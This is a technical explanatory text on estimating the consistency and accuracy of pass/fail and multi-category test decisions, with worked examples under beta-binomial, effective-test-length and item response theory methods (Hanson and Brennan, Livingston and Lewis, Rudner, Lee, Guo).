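The people who pass are those who should pass, minus the false failures, plus the false passes. So the rate of false passes minus the rate of false failures equals the pass rate minus the share who should pass. At 0.75, the pass rate is 0.4 and the share who should pass is 0.25, so the difference is 0.15. The two kinds of error are equally common only if the test passes as many people as it should.

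Lee and colleagues (2000) suggest that the statistically best true cutoff is the true score at which a person has an even chance of passing or failing. With this cutoff, the right decision is the more likely one for everybody, and the two error rates are roughly equal. In the example, this cutoff is 0.614. They stress that this concerns only a cutoff's statistical properties, and that the usual ways of setting a standard also require information about the test's content. A licensing board that has decided safe practice requires a true score of 0.75 can't switch to 0.614 just because the error rates look better.

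The board could also change the cut score. Suppose it keeps 0.75 as the standard but requires all four answers to be right. False passes fall from 0.174 to 0.047 and false failures rise from 0.024 to 0.097, so their total falls from 0.198 to 0.145. Consistency rises to 0.822, while kappa falls to 0.444.

### When the equations have no valid solution

A small change to the four-question example produces impossible limits. Suppose the scores stay the same, but two of the questions are slightly harder, so that 39% of people get each of those right and 61% get each of the others right. KR-20 is then 0.70, compared with a KR-21 of 0.667, and *k* is 0.154. The same steps now give a lower limit of −0.011 and an upper limit of 1.011, but a proportion of right answers must be between 0 and 1.

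Hanson notes that the shape parameters may also come out negative, or the equation for them may have no real solution. In all these cases, his method matches only the first three moments exactly. These determine *a*, *b* and *u* once *l* is set, so the method looks for the value of *l* that brings the kurtosis as close as possible to its target. The search starts with the two solutions where *l* = 0 or *u* = 1, and Hanson found that one of these was almost always the best.

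In the example, both are the same curve, running from 0 to 1 with *a* = *b* = 0.929. Its kurtosis is 1.765, a little below the target of 1.796. Consistency is 0.788 and kappa is 0.558, slightly higher than the binomial figures.

A current program for the statistics language R, described in R Documentation's *An Implementation of the Hanson and Brennan Approach*, by default falls back on the simpler two-parameter curve if the four-parameter fit fails. In a symmetric group like this one, the two fallbacks agree, but in a lopsided group Hanson's keeps the skewness of the true scores and the simpler one generally doesn't. So two programs described as implementing Hanson and Brennan's approach can give different answers for the same data.

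Even a valid solution sometimes has a fitted upper limit below the true cutoff, as Lee and colleagues found on one of ACT's job-skills tests. Under such a curve nobody should pass, so every pass counts as false and the false-failure rate is exactly zero. Lee and colleagues think this may not matter much, because very few people would have such high true scores anyway. They also point out that the two-parameter model avoids the problem, since its curve always runs from 0 to 1. A reported false-failure rate of zero is a reason to check whether the fitted upper limit was below the cutoff.

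### How much the choice of model matters

According to Lee and colleagues, Hanson and Brennan found that the four-parameter curve fitted real scores better than the two-parameter one. Switching from a binomial to a compound binomial model of random error made very little difference. Hanson and Brennan also recommended checking how well a model fits before using its indices.

The small effect of the compound binomial is compatible with Lord's finding of significant misfit under the binomial error model. Lord was predicting how many people would get each pair of scores, while a consistency index adds those counts into a few large groups, where small errors can cancel. With enough examinees, a discrepancy can also be statistically significant without being large. For a pass/fail index on an ordinary test, the binomial is probably good enough, and it avoids having to estimate *k*.

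The shape of the true-score curve is a harder problem, because a good fit to the observed scores can't fully settle it. For example, a second group taking the same four-question test, with binomial luck, might have only three kinds of people: 5 in 18 have a true score of 0.113, 8 in 18 have 0.5, and 5 in 18 have 0.887. This group would also produce each score from 0 to 4 exactly a fifth of the time, so no test of fit could distinguish it from the group with the flat curve, however many people took part.

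The two groups have almost the same consistency, 0.772 and 0.771, but very different error rates. With a true cutoff of 0.625, the group with the flat curve has a false-pass rate of 0.095 and a false-failure rate of 0.070. The group with three kinds of people has a false-pass rate of 0.140 and a false-failure rate of 0.018. Most of its false passes come from people with a true score of 0.5, who should fail but pass 31% of the time.

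Such a group is artificial, and a four-question test gives unusually little information. If luck is binomial, the distribution of scores on a test with *n* questions determines the first *n* moments of the true scores, so a longer test rules out more alternatives. Still, an estimate of consistency seems more trustworthy than an estimate of false passes from the same model. Consistency compares two observed scores, and we have the distribution of one of them. The false-pass rate depends on exactly where people's true scores are relative to the cutoff, and we rely on the assumed shape of the true-score distribution for that.

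Wilcox's *On False-Positive and False-Negative Decisions with a Mastery Test* (1979) gives upper and lower bounds on the rates of wrong passes and wrong failures without assuming a shape for the true-score distribution. A range is less convenient than a single figure, but where a wrong pass has serious consequences, the upper bound on wrong passes may be the number an examiner needs most.

### Small groups, retakes and longer tests

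All these figures also vary from one sample of examinees to the next. *Statistical Inference for two Reliability Indices in Mastery Testing* (Huynh, 1979) derives standard errors for *p* and kappa under the two-parameter model, and *Statistical Inference for False Positive and False Negative Error Rates* (Huynh, 1980) does the same for the two error rates. Huynh's simulations suggest that the standard errors are usable with as few as 25 people if KR-21 is reasonably high, but a less reliable test needs a large sample. These standard errors assume the model is correct, so they would be just as small for the flat curve even if the group really consisted of three kinds of people.

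Many exams let people who fail try again. This adds false passes, because people below the standard who failed get another chance to pass by luck. If everyone who fails the four-question test with a true cutoff of 0.625 retakes it once, and nobody learns anything in between, false passes rise from 0.095 to 0.161 and false failures drop from 0.070 to 0.022. Huynh's *Error Rates in Competency Testing When Test Retaking Is Permitted* (1990) gives formulas for such cases under the beta-binomial model and under the Rasch model, which takes the difficulty of each question into account. He expected the Rasch estimates to be more accurate, but the two models' estimates differed little in a number of practical situations.

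A longer test reduces both kinds of error at once. If we double the example to eight questions with a cut score of 6, and again put the true cutoff half a question below it, total errors fall from 0.166 to 0.121. Wilcox used his bounds to decide how long a test needs to be.

The count of wrong passes and wrong failures also depends on how we define a true score. *Determining test length to control for false-positive and false-negative error rates* (Wilcox, 1980) distinguishes the chance of getting a typical question right from the chance of having acquired a typical skill. A pupil who has acquired 60% of the skills in a course and guesses among four options on everything else will get 70% of the questions right in the long run. With a standard of 0.7, passing this pupil is the right decision under the first definition and a false pass under the second.

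## What if the score is not a count of right answers?

All the methods so far require *n*, the number of right/wrong questions on the test. Many exams don't have such a number. In much of the United States, would-be lawyers take a 200-question multiple-choice test and write essays. *Estimating Classification Consistency for Complex Assessments* (Wan, Brennan and Lee, 2007) uses results from one jurisdiction that set ten essays, each marked from 1 to 12, and another that set nine, each marked from 1 to 5. Each jurisdiction also chooses how much the essays count. Livingston (1984) pointed out in *Estimating the Reliability of Classifications Based on Composite Scores* that methods assuming a known number of equally weighted questions can't handle scores like these.

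### Why the binomial model breaks down

With right/wrong questions, a person's true score determines how much their results vary. Someone with a true score of 0.6 on ten questions gets 6 on average, with a variance of 2.4. If one essay worth ten points replaces the ten questions, the same person might still average 6, but that average doesn't determine how much their marks vary. If they would get exactly 6 every time, the variance is 0. If they would get full marks 60% of the time and nothing otherwise, the variance is 24. Questions with partial credit have the same problem in a milder form.

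Weights cause a different error. If each of the ten questions counts for two points, the maximum score rises to 20, but the test is no more informative. The person's scores now have a variance of 9.6. A binomial model with 20 questions would give a variance of 4.8, making the decisions look more repeatable than they are.

Real exams often combine several of these complications. One of Brennan and Wan's examples has 30 multiple-choice questions and two essays, with two people marking each essay on a five-point scale. A candidate's four essay marks are not independent, because someone who is lucky with a topic is likely to get a higher mark from both markers. The exam board might then rescale the essay marks, give the two parts equal weight, and convert the total to a reporting scale with a non-linear formula.

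### Effective test length

*Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores* (Livingston and Lewis, 1993) replaces the real test with an imaginary one of right/wrong questions. The method appeared in a journal as *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Test Scores* (1995). The imaginary test has just enough questions to be exactly as reliable as the real one, and Livingston and Lewis called this number of questions the effective test length. Their definition, quoted on the software page *ETL*, also requires the questions to be equally difficult and the answers to be independent of one another once the true score is fixed.

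If *M* is the mean score, *s*² the variance, *r* the reliability, and min and max the lowest and highest possible scores,

effective test length = [(*M* − min)(max − *M*) − *r* *s*²] / [*s*²(1 − *r*)]

The formula can be derived with the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. By the definition of reliability, the error variance is *s*²(1 − *r*). On a test with *n* right/wrong questions, someone with true score *t* has an error variance of *t*(1 − *t*)/*n*. The true scores have a mean of *M* and a variance of *r* *s*², so the average of *t*(1 − *t*)/*n* over the group is [*M*(1 − *M*) − *r* *s*²]/*n*. Setting this average equal to *s*²(1 − *r*) and solving for *n* gives the formula.

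This is the KR-21 formula solved for the number of questions, given the reliability. For the earlier ten-question group, which had a KR-21 of 0.60, it gives 10. The result is the same if every question is worth two points.

Suppose an exam has scores from 0 to 100, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 12. If its reliability is 0.85, the effective test length is

(70 × 30 − 0.85 × 144) / (144 × 0.15) = 1977.6 / 21.6 = 91.6

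which rounds to 92 questions. With a reliability of 0.80 it would be 69, and with 0.90 it would be 137. Going from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the error variance, so the imaginary test has to be about twice as long.

The effective length can be quite different from the number of questions on the real test. Lee analysed a state science test with 40 right/wrong questions and 7 questions worth up to 3 points each, for a maximum score of 61. The mean score was 35.7, the standard deviation 9.57 and the reliability 0.848. With these values, the formula gives an effective length of 59, although the test has 47 questions.

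### Which reliability to use

Reliability coefficients differ in what they count as error. Suppose a second form of the exam is three points harder for everyone. The candidates keep the same ranking, so a coefficient based only on relative standing doesn't change, even though some people who passed the first form would fail the second. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a coefficient based on absolute error, which includes differences in difficulty between forms. They used phi, which comes from generalizability theory, a framework for splitting the variance of scores into its sources.

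Lee makes the same recommendation and adds that the binomial model implies this kind of error anyway. The model treats each form as a random draw of questions, so some forms will be harder than others. The choice of reliability estimate also changes the effective length slightly. Lee's model gave a reliability of 0.848 for the science test, while phi for the same test was 0.853, which would raise the effective length from 59 to 61.

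The reliability coefficient should also cover every source of luck that the decision is meant to withstand. If an essay exam's coefficient reflects only the choice of questions, the effective length will be too high for judging whether a different marker would reach the same decision. The formula can't correct for this, because it uses whatever reliability the user supplies.

Weights also affect the calculation through the reliability of the total. Suppose a multiple-choice section has a reliability of 0.90, an essay section has a reliability of 0.70, and both are on scales with the same standard deviation. Wan and colleagues found that the correlation between the two parts of the bar exams, corrected for measurement error, was about 0.90. With that correlation and independent errors, an equally weighted total has a reliability of 0.88. Giving the essays double weight lowers it to 0.83, because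 the less reliable section counts for more.

### The remaining steps

The next step is to convert each person's score to the scale of the imaginary test. On the exam with an effective length of 92, a cut score of 75 out of 100 becomes 69 out of 92.

From here, the method follows Hanson and Brennan's, modeling true scores with a four-parameter beta curve and luck with a binomial distribution. The table below shows the results at each of the three reliabilities, assuming that the fitted curve runs from 0 to 1 and the true cutoff is 0.75.

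| Reliability | Effective length | Cut score | Consistency | Accuracy | False passes | False failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 69 | 52 | 0.805 | 0.859 | 0.086 | 0.055 |
| 0.85 | 92 | 69 | 0.831 | 0.878 | 0.077 | 0.045 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 103 | 0.864 | 0.903 | 0.056 | 0.041 |

The rows use the same scores and differ only in reliability. Someone who reports a reliability of 0.90 when the right figure is 0.80 would estimate false passes at 5.6% of candidates instead of 8.6%.

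The last step adjusts the tables to match the pass rate on the actual exam. With a reliability of 0.85, the model predicts that 38.5% pass. Suppose the actual pass rate was 36%. The simplest adjustment multiplies both entries for people who passed by 0.36/0.385, and both entries for people who failed by 0.64/0.615. False passes fall from 0.077 to 0.071, false failures rise from 0.045 to 0.047, and accuracy rises slightly to 0.881.

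In the consistency table, the same adjustment applies only to the form people actually took, so the table is no longer symmetric. Consistency becomes 0.833. The adjusted table compares the decisions made on that form with those the model predicts for a second form.

This adjustment corrects the pass rate but not the model's estimate of the share of people who passed but should have failed. That estimate is about 20% both before and after.

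### How well the substitute works

Livingston and Lewis checked their estimates of accuracy and consistency against actual values, and most were within one percentage point. Nobody can observe real candidates' true scores, so the "actual" accuracy in any such check must come from simulated candidates or from a stand-in for the true score, such as the result of a much longer test. The finding is encouraging, but it applies when the reliability is right. In the table above, raising the reliability from 0.80 to 0.90 changes accuracy by more than four percentage points and consistency by almost six.

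Livingston and Lewis also found that the effective length is sensitive to the lowest and highest possible scores the user enters, while accuracy and consistency are not. In the example, suppose that even someone who knows nothing gets 20 points, so we enter 20 as the minimum. The effective length drops from 92 to 64, but the average error variance stays the same because the reliability and the variance of the scores haven't changed. The new minimum only changes how the error is spread along the scale. For someone with a true score of 75 points, the standard deviation of observed scores rises from 4.5 to 4.6, which hardly affects decisions at a cut score of 75. For someone with a true score of 30, it falls from 4.8 to 3.3, but that person almost never passes either way.

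The effective length matches only the average amount of error. Under the binomial distribution, error is always smaller near the ends of the scale than in the middle, but essay marks may not follow this pattern. With an effective length of 92, the model gives someone with a true score of 90 points a standard deviation of 3.1 points. If the real standard deviation were the same for everyone, it would be 4.6. A cut score of 90 would then lead to more wrong decisions than the method predicts, even with the correct reliability. At a cut score of 75, the difference is small.

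Brennan and Wan described parts of the method as rather ad hoc, but added that this didn't make it flawed. That seems fair, since the imaginary test is a convenient device that isn't based on a theory of how people write essays. It therefore makes sense to check how well the fitted curve reproduces the real scores, especially around the cut.

*Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications in a Standards-Referenced Assessment* (Young and Yoon, 1998) applied the method to mathematics and English exams that American pupils in grades 4, 8 and 10 took in 1996. Across the grades and subjects, its estimates of the share of pupils accurately classified as having met the standard ranged from 85% to 98%, and its estimates of the share consistently classified ranged from 77% to 96%.

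### Differences between programs

Current software doesn't always follow the original method. *LL.CA*, the documentation for a version in the R package betafunctions, lists two differences. The package adds several accuracy statistics, and it calculates consistency with Hanson's 1991 formulas, whereas the original, according to the documentation, split the test in half. That description of the original is doubtful, because Livingston and Lewis's summary describes two alternate forms that are independent once the true score is fixed. Wan and colleagues also treat the consistency calculation as the same as Hanson and Brennan's.

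A clearer difference is that the package skips the final adjustment. Its code, *R/classification.R*, calculates both tables from the fitted model and never adjusts them to the observed pass rate, so in the example it would report the unadjusted accuracy of 0.878. The gap between the adjusted and unadjusted figures would be larger on an exam where the model predicts the pass rate badly.

The code also rounds the cut score down when it calculates consistency. With an effective length of 69, a cut score of 75 out of 100 becomes 51.75. The package would use 51, or about 74 on the original scale, where the table above uses 52. People who compare figures from two programs should check both details before they conclude that one exam is better than another.

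### Two alternatives

In *Pass-Fail Reliability for Tests With Cut Scores*, Breyer and Lewis (1994) estimate consistency by splitting the exam into two similar halves. Each half gets its own cut score, and the two must add up to the cut score for the whole exam. They count how many people pass both halves, one half or neither, then find the correlation between two bell-shaped variables that would produce those counts. The Spearman-Brown formula, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), turns this into an estimate of the correlation between two full-length exams. Suppose half the candidates pass each half-test and 75% get the same result on both. The correlation is then 0.71 between the halves and an estimated 0.83 between full-length exams, and the normal-curve shortcut from earlier gives a consistency of 0.81. The method works for right/wrong questions, partial credit or a mixture, but the result can depend heavily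 on how the tester divides the exam. For the bar exams, Wan and colleagues paired each of the two 100-question multiple-choice sessions with a random half of the essays, did this three times and averaged the results.

Lee's compound multinomial method extends Subkoviak's to questions with more than two possible marks. It takes the proportion of questions on which a person got each mark as their chance of getting that mark on a new question, then works out how likely every possible total is. If the exam has different kinds of question, it does this separately for each kind and combines the totals using the exam's weights, assuming that luck on one kind is independent of luck on another. For example, two people might both score 14 out of 21 on the science test's seven partial-credit questions. One gets 2 points on every question. The other gets 3 points on four, 2 points on one and nothing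 on two. The method predicts that the first person's total would never vary, while the second person's would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. So two people with the same total can have different conditional indices, which is impossible with right/wrong questions. Seven answers are also plainly too few to justify predicting that the first person's total would never vary.

Raw proportions caused the same problem in Subkoviak's method. Lee recommends a correction for group figures:

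corrected proportion = √*r* × (own proportion) + (1 − √*r*) × (group's mean proportion)

This correction uses √*r* where Subkoviak's adjustment used *r*. In the earlier ten-question group, someone with 8 right answers gets a corrected proportion of 0.77, compared with a raw proportion of 0.80 and 0.74 under Subkoviak's adjustment. Across that group, the corrected proportions have a standard deviation of 0.172, the same as that of the true scores.

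Estimating accuracy is still as awkward as under Subkoviak's method, because Lee treats the category a person was placed in as their true category. Livingston and Lewis use the actual result as the observed decision and estimate the person's true standing from the fitted curve, which seems more natural.

Lee compared the methods on the science test, using made-up cut scores of 15, 30 and 45 to sort about 4,200 pupils into four categories. A false positive here is a pupil placed in too high a category, and a false negative is one placed in too low a category.

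| Method | Consistency | Kappa | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compound multinomial | 0.727 | 0.564 | 0.805 | 0.096 | 0.099 |
| Compound multinomial, corrected | 0.721 | 0.536 | 0.800 | 0.114 | 0.086 |
| Livingston and Lewis | 0.709 | 0.520 | 0.793 | 0.104 | 0.103 |

The two methods' accuracy figures differ by only about one percentage point, but their error figures differ more. The corrected version gives about a third more false positives than false negatives, while Livingston and Lewis's method gives almost equal numbers of each. With real pupils, we can't tell which method is right.

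### Weighted totals in recent work

Exams with several sections often let a strong result in one make up for a weak result in another. Psychometricians call the total on such an exam a compensatory score. In *Classification Accuracy and Consistency of Compensatory Composite Test Scores*, Setzer, Cheng and Liu (2023) observe that there is still little research on accuracy and consistency for these scores, almost forty years after Livingston's first paper on composites. They demonstrate two ways to estimate both indices and apply them to a high-stakes licensing exam. The two methods gave very similar results in a simulation.

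A method that works only from the total, such as Livingston and Lewis's, suits this kind of exam but not one that also sets a minimum score for each section. A candidate with a comfortable total can still fail that second kind of exam because of one section, and the reliability of the total doesn't show how likely that is to happen by bad luck.

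## How does item response theory give the same figures?

Livingston and Lewis's method summarises a whole exam as one effective length, then uses the binomial distribution to determine the error at each point on the scale. Item response theory instead derives the error from the individual questions, by modelling the chance that a person answers each one correctly given the person's ability and the question's properties. Testing programmes that already use such a model, for example to put different versions of an exam on one scale, can estimate accuracy and consistency with little extra work. Researchers have also fitted these models to AI systems, treating each system as a test-taker.

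### Ability, questions and information

Ability, written θ, takes the place of the true score. It has no natural units, so analysts usually set the scale to give the group a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For right/wrong questions, the three-parameter logistic model gives the chance of a right answer as

*P*(θ) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

The difficulty *b* places the question on the ability scale. The discrimination *a* determines how steeply the chance of a right answer rises with ability, and *c* is the chance that someone with very low ability gets the question right by guessing. The two-parameter model sets *c* to 0, and the one-parameter model also gives every question the same *a*. Some programs multiply *a* by 1.7, so comparing values from different programs requires checking whether each one does this.

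Suppose a test has 25 questions, each with *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0. Someone with an ability of 0 has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, so their total score averages 12.5 with a standard deviation of 2.5. Near an ability of 0, the expected total rises by 6.25 questions per unit of ability. A typical error of 2.5 questions in the total therefore corresponds to a standard error of 2.5/6.25 = 0.40 in this person's ability estimate.

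The general version of this calculation uses the test information *I*(θ), which is the sum of a contribution from each question. Without guessing, the formulas are

*I*(θ) = Σ *a*² *P*(θ)(1 − *P*(θ))

SE(θ) = 1/√*I*(θ)

In the example, each question contributes 0.25 to the information, the total is 6.25, and the standard error is again 0.40. Halving the standard error requires four times as much information, or about four times as many similar questions.

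When guessing isn't possible, a question gives the most information about people who have an even chance of answering it correctly. Someone with an ability of 3 would get each of these questions right 95% of the time, so the test gives little information about them and their standard error is 0.94. Guessing also reduces information. If *c* were 0.2, each question would contribute 0.167 instead of 0.25 for a person whose ability equals its difficulty.

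### Rudner's method

Rudner (2001), in *Computing the Expected Proportions of Misclassified Examinees*, treats a person's ability estimate as normally distributed around their true ability, with SE(θ) as the standard deviation. The examiner passes everyone whose estimate is at or above a cut *C* on the ability scale, and *C* is also the true cutoff. The chance of passing is then

*P*(pass | θ) = Φ((θ − *C*)/SE(θ))

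where Φ(*z*) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of *z*.

Suppose someone's true ability is 0.30 above the cut, with a standard error of 0.40. The cut is then 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 standard errors below their true ability. They should pass, so their accuracy is Φ(0.75) = 0.773. The other 0.227 of the curve is below the cut, so their consistency is 0.773² + 0.227² = 0.649. Rudner covered only accuracy. *Comparison of Classification Accuracy and Consistency Indices Under the Item Response Theory* (Yakut and Önen, 2025) credits Wyse and Hao with extending the method to consistency in 2012.

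For a group, the error rates are the same weighted sums as in Hanson and Brennan's method, with a normal curve for luck and a distribution of true ability, *g*(θ), in place of the beta curve:

false passes = ∫ Φ((θ − *C*)/SE(θ)) *g*(θ) dθ, over abilities below *C*

false failures = ∫ [1 − Φ((θ − *C*)/SE(θ))] *g*(θ) dθ, over abilities at or above *C*

Rudner suggests either estimating the distribution of ability from a pilot sample or assuming that it is normal.

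Rudner illustrates the method with 50 made-up questions, a normally distributed group and a cut of −0.25, which about 60% of people should pass. The table gives his results for this test, the same test with ten more questions aimed exactly at the cut, and the original test with the pass mark lowered to −0.40 while the standard stays at −0.25. He calls people at or above the standard true masters.

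| | 50 questions | 60 questions | 50 questions, lower pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False failures, share of everyone | 5.0% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| False passes, share of everyone | 6.5% | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| True masters who fail | 8.5% | 6.1% | 4.6% |
| True non-masters who pass | 15.8% | 11.7% | 23.8% |
| Accuracy | 88.5% | 91.7% | 87.5% |

Rudner's text also prints the first accuracy as 89.1%, but the entries in his table add up to 88.5%. His reliability of 0.92 for the 50-question test looks wrong too. He gives an average standard error of 0.393, so with a true variance of 1, the true variance as a share of the observed variance would be about 1/(1 + 0.393²) = 0.87. The 0.92 matches √(1 − 0.393²), so he may have reported a correlation between true and estimated ability instead.

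The ten extra questions work well because they add information where decisions are hardest. Rudner thinks the gain might not justify the cost, unless wrongly failing a competent person is expensive.

He is more critical of lowering the pass mark to allow for measurement error, because error is as likely to raise a person's score as to lower it. He thinks the adjustment makes sense only as an allowance for uncertainty about where the standard should be. That seems too strict, because an examiner who considers a false failure much worse than a false pass has a good reason to lower the pass mark, even though doing so increases false passes by half in this example.

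Rudner's treatment of retakes is less reliable. He cubes the 8.5% and concludes that only 0.06% of true masters would fail three times in a row. This assumes that every true master has the same chance of failing, but the ones who fail are mostly just above the cut and could easily fail again. If we assume a constant standard error above the cut, set to produce his 5.0% of false failures, about 0.9% of true masters would fail all three times, roughly fifteen times his figure. He also puts the chance that a true non-master passes at least once in three tries at 0.428. Even on his own assumptions it should be 1 − 0.842³ = 0.403, and allowing for differences between people lowers it to about 0.34.

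### Five categories and partial credit

*Expected Classification Accuracy* (Rudner, 2005) extends the method to questions with partial credit and to more than two categories. For partial credit, only the information formula changes. With several categories, a person's accuracy is the area under their curve between the two cuts on either side of their true ability.

His example is a reading test for eighth-graders in Maryland, with ten partial-credit questions and five score categories. The expected accuracy is 81.4%. He also tried a shortcut that uses only the standard errors that test contractors routinely publish for the cut scores, and draws straight lines between them to fill in the rest of the scale. This gives 78.0%. Most of the difference comes from the lowest category, where the published standard error rises from 11 at a score of 490 to 60 at a score of 375. The real standard error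 probably stays low for a while and then climbs steeply, in which case the straight line is too high between those two scores.

An accuracy of 81.4% was too low for individual results, and the testing agency reported only group results. The test did well for that purpose. About as many people were placed too high as too low, so the expected share in each category was within about half a percentage point of the true share. Rudner calculates that accuracy would rise to 91% if every standard error were halved and to 95% if every one were divided by four. By the square-root rule, those improvements would take roughly 40 and 160 questions of the same quality.

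### Lee's method for total scores

Many exams use an item response model but pass or fail people on their total score. Lee keeps the total score and uses the model to work out the chance of each possible total for a person with a given ability.

The difficulty is the number of ways to reach a total. A 46-question test has about 70 trillion patterns of right and wrong answers. Lord and Wingersky published a recursion in 1984 that avoids listing them by adding one question at a time. If *f*ⱼ(*x*) is the chance of having *x* right after *j* questions, and *P*ⱼ is the chance of getting question *j* right,

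*f*ⱼ(*x*) = *f*ⱼ₋₁(*x*)(1 − *P*ⱼ) + *f*ⱼ₋₁(*x* − 1)*P*ⱼ

A person has *x* right after the new question if they had *x* right before it and got the new question wrong, or had *x* − 1 right and got it right. Suppose someone's chances of answering three questions correctly are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3.

| Questions so far | 0 right | 1 right | 2 right | 3 right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.900 | | |
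| 2 | 0.040 | 0.420 | 0.540 | |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.306 | 0.504 | 0.162 |

For instance, the 0.504 is 0.540 × 0.7 + 0.420 × 0.3. If the cut score is 2, this person passes with probability 0.504 + 0.162 = 0.666. Later versions of the recursion handle partial credit and weighted questions.

The person's true standing is a pass if their expected total, the sum of their chances of answering each question correctly, reaches the true cutoff. Here the expected total is 1.8 and the true cutoff is 2, so the person should fail, and their accuracy is only 0.334. Consistency and the group averages are then calculated as before.

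On the earlier 25-question test, Lee's and Rudner's methods give nearly the same chance of passing for someone with an ability of 0.30. That person has a 0.574 chance of answering each question correctly and an expected total of 14.4. With a cut score of 13, Lee's method gives an exact chance of passing of 0.775. Rudner's method, with the cut at an ability of 0, gives 0.773, or 0.771 without rounding the standard error to 0.40.

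The two methods can disagree badly about people at the extremes. The documentation for the R package irtQ has an example of a 20-question test with three categories. For someone with an ability of −4, far below both cuts, Rudner's method gives only a 71% chance of the lowest category and a 23% chance of the highest. The test provides so little information at that ability that the standard error is over 6, and a normal curve that wide extends past both cuts. Lee's method, with slightly different cuts, gives the same person a 98.9% chance of the lowest category, because it is based on likely test scores and someone who can only guess will get about 3 questions right. Only about 3 people in 100,000 would have an ability that low in the group assumed in irtQ, so the disagreement hardly affects the group's accuracy. It could matter for a group that is much weaker than the test's designers expected.

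### Why Lee's figures are slightly higher than the older methods'

Lee applied six combinations of item response models to a mathematics test that 500 pupils took. Consistency was about 0.88 under all six, compared with 0.855 under Livingston and Lewis's method and 0.862 under the corrected compound multinomial. Accuracy was about 0.914, compared with 0.897 and 0.900 under those two methods. On the state science test, the item response models also gave higher figures for both indices than the older methods did.

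Lee attributes most of the gap to how each method defines a second test. His method assumes closely matched forms, while the older methods assume randomly drawn questions. So the higher figures aren't evidence that item response theory measures people more precisely. An examiner whose forms vary noticeably in difficulty should probably use the lower figures.

The choice of item response model had little effect on estimated accuracy. On the science test, the simplest combination of models failed a test of fit on 40 of the 47 questions and the best-fitting combination failed on only 6, but their accuracy estimates were 0.822 and 0.820. The error rates varied more, with false positives ranging from 8.7% to 11.7% across the six combinations.

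### The same accuracy, but different people passing

Lathrop used both methods on the 46-question undergraduate test described earlier, where the cut score of 27 corresponds to an ability of 0.0245.

| Method | Accuracy | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rudner, decisions on estimated ability | 0.879 | 0.833 |
| Lee, decisions on total score | 0.875 | 0.831 |

The figures are almost identical, but the choice of scale changed the pass/fail result for 192 of the more than 2,800 students, or nearly 7%. Under the three-parameter model, the ability estimate depends on which questions a student got right as well as how many, so two students with 27 right can get different estimates, and only one of them might pass. This can't happen under the one-parameter model, which gives everyone with the same total the same estimate.

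An accuracy index is an average over the group, so two rules can have the same accuracy and still pass different people. Lathrop (2015) warns in *Classification Accuracy and Consistency under Item Response Theory*, the manual for the software he used, that the two methods generally do not estimate the same index. One describes decisions based on ability estimates, and the other describes decisions based on total scores. Lathrop and Cheng (2013) had already explored this distinction with simulations in *Two Approaches to Estimation of Classification Accuracy Rate Under Item Response Theory*.

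Lathrop advises using the method that matches the scale on which the examiner makes the decision. He also recommends basing the decision itself on the ability estimate if there is evidence that the two- or three-parameter model fits better than the one-parameter model, because the estimate then uses more of the information in the answers than the total score does. On a computerised adaptive test, total scores aren't comparable whichever model fits, because people get different questions and possibly different numbers of them.

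### Guo's method

In *Expected Classification Accuracy using the Latent Distribution*, Guo (2006) drops the assumption that the error in an ability estimate is normally distributed. He calculates the likelihood, which is the probability of a person's exact answers at each possible ability, and rescales it so that the area under the curve is 1. The chance that the decision is wrong is the area on the other side of the cut from the person's estimate.

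The likelihood need not be symmetrical. Guo shows one from a 35-question test that falls more slowly on the low-ability side. Guessing could produce this shape, because a few right answers to hard questions might come from luck or from high ability.

Guo compared the methods on a 32-question state test that sorted about 6,100 pupils into three categories. His method gave an accuracy of 0.870 and Rudner's gave 0.858. He expects his method to be more robust on short tests, where the normal curve is a poor approximation, but he had no true classifications, so he could not tell which figure was closer to the real accuracy.

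### Averaging over people or over the population

In Rudner's formulas, the curve shows where estimates will fall for someone with a given true ability. For both methods, Guo instead centres the curve on each person's estimate and treats it as showing where their true ability might be. He then averages over the people who took the test. Lee calls averaging over individual estimates the P method, and integrating over a distribution of ability the D method.

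The switch can bias the accuracy figure even though a normal curve is symmetrical. The P method tends to overstate accuracy with unadjusted estimates, because they are too spread out, like the raw proportions in Subkoviak's method. It tends to understate accuracy when the estimates are pulled towards the group mean, as in Bayesian scoring.

The size of the bias is easy to calculate when true ability is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the cut is at the mean and the standard error is the same for everyone. If *S* is the standard deviation of the abilities that go into the calculation, the result is

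accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(*S*/SE)/π

The D method uses the true abilities, so *S* = 1. Unadjusted estimates have *S* = √(1 + SE²), and estimates pulled towards the mean have *S* = 1/√(1 + SE²).

| Standard error | Reliability | Integrating over the population | Averaging over unadjusted estimates | Averaging over pulled estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.879 | 0.887 | 0.871 |
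| 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.785 | 0.822 | 0.746 |

In this setting, the D method is exact. The P method is off by less than a percentage point on the more reliable test and by almost four points on the less reliable one. Lathrop's figures also come from the P method with unadjusted estimates, so they may be slightly too high.

In practice, the figures do not always match exactly. In Lee's analysis, consistency under the two methods never differed by more than 0.006. On irtQ's 20-question test, Rudner's method gives an accuracy of 0.788 when it integrates and 0.799 when it averages over estimates, while Lee's method gives 0.784 both ways. Perhaps a third of the difference for Rudner's method arises because irtQ's example integrates over a coarse grid of abilities with one point exactly on a cut, which gives almost 9% of the population an accuracy of one half.

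Liu (2024), in *Classification consistency and accuracy indices for simple structure multidimensional item response theory*, tested five approaches on exams that measure several related abilities. The approaches that used unadjusted estimates generally had more bias but varied less from sample to sample than those that used pulled estimates. Liu and Lee (2025), in *Classification Consistency and Accuracy Indices for Simple Structure MIRT Model*, report that all five approaches performed well overall, but that the type of ability estimate could make a significant difference.

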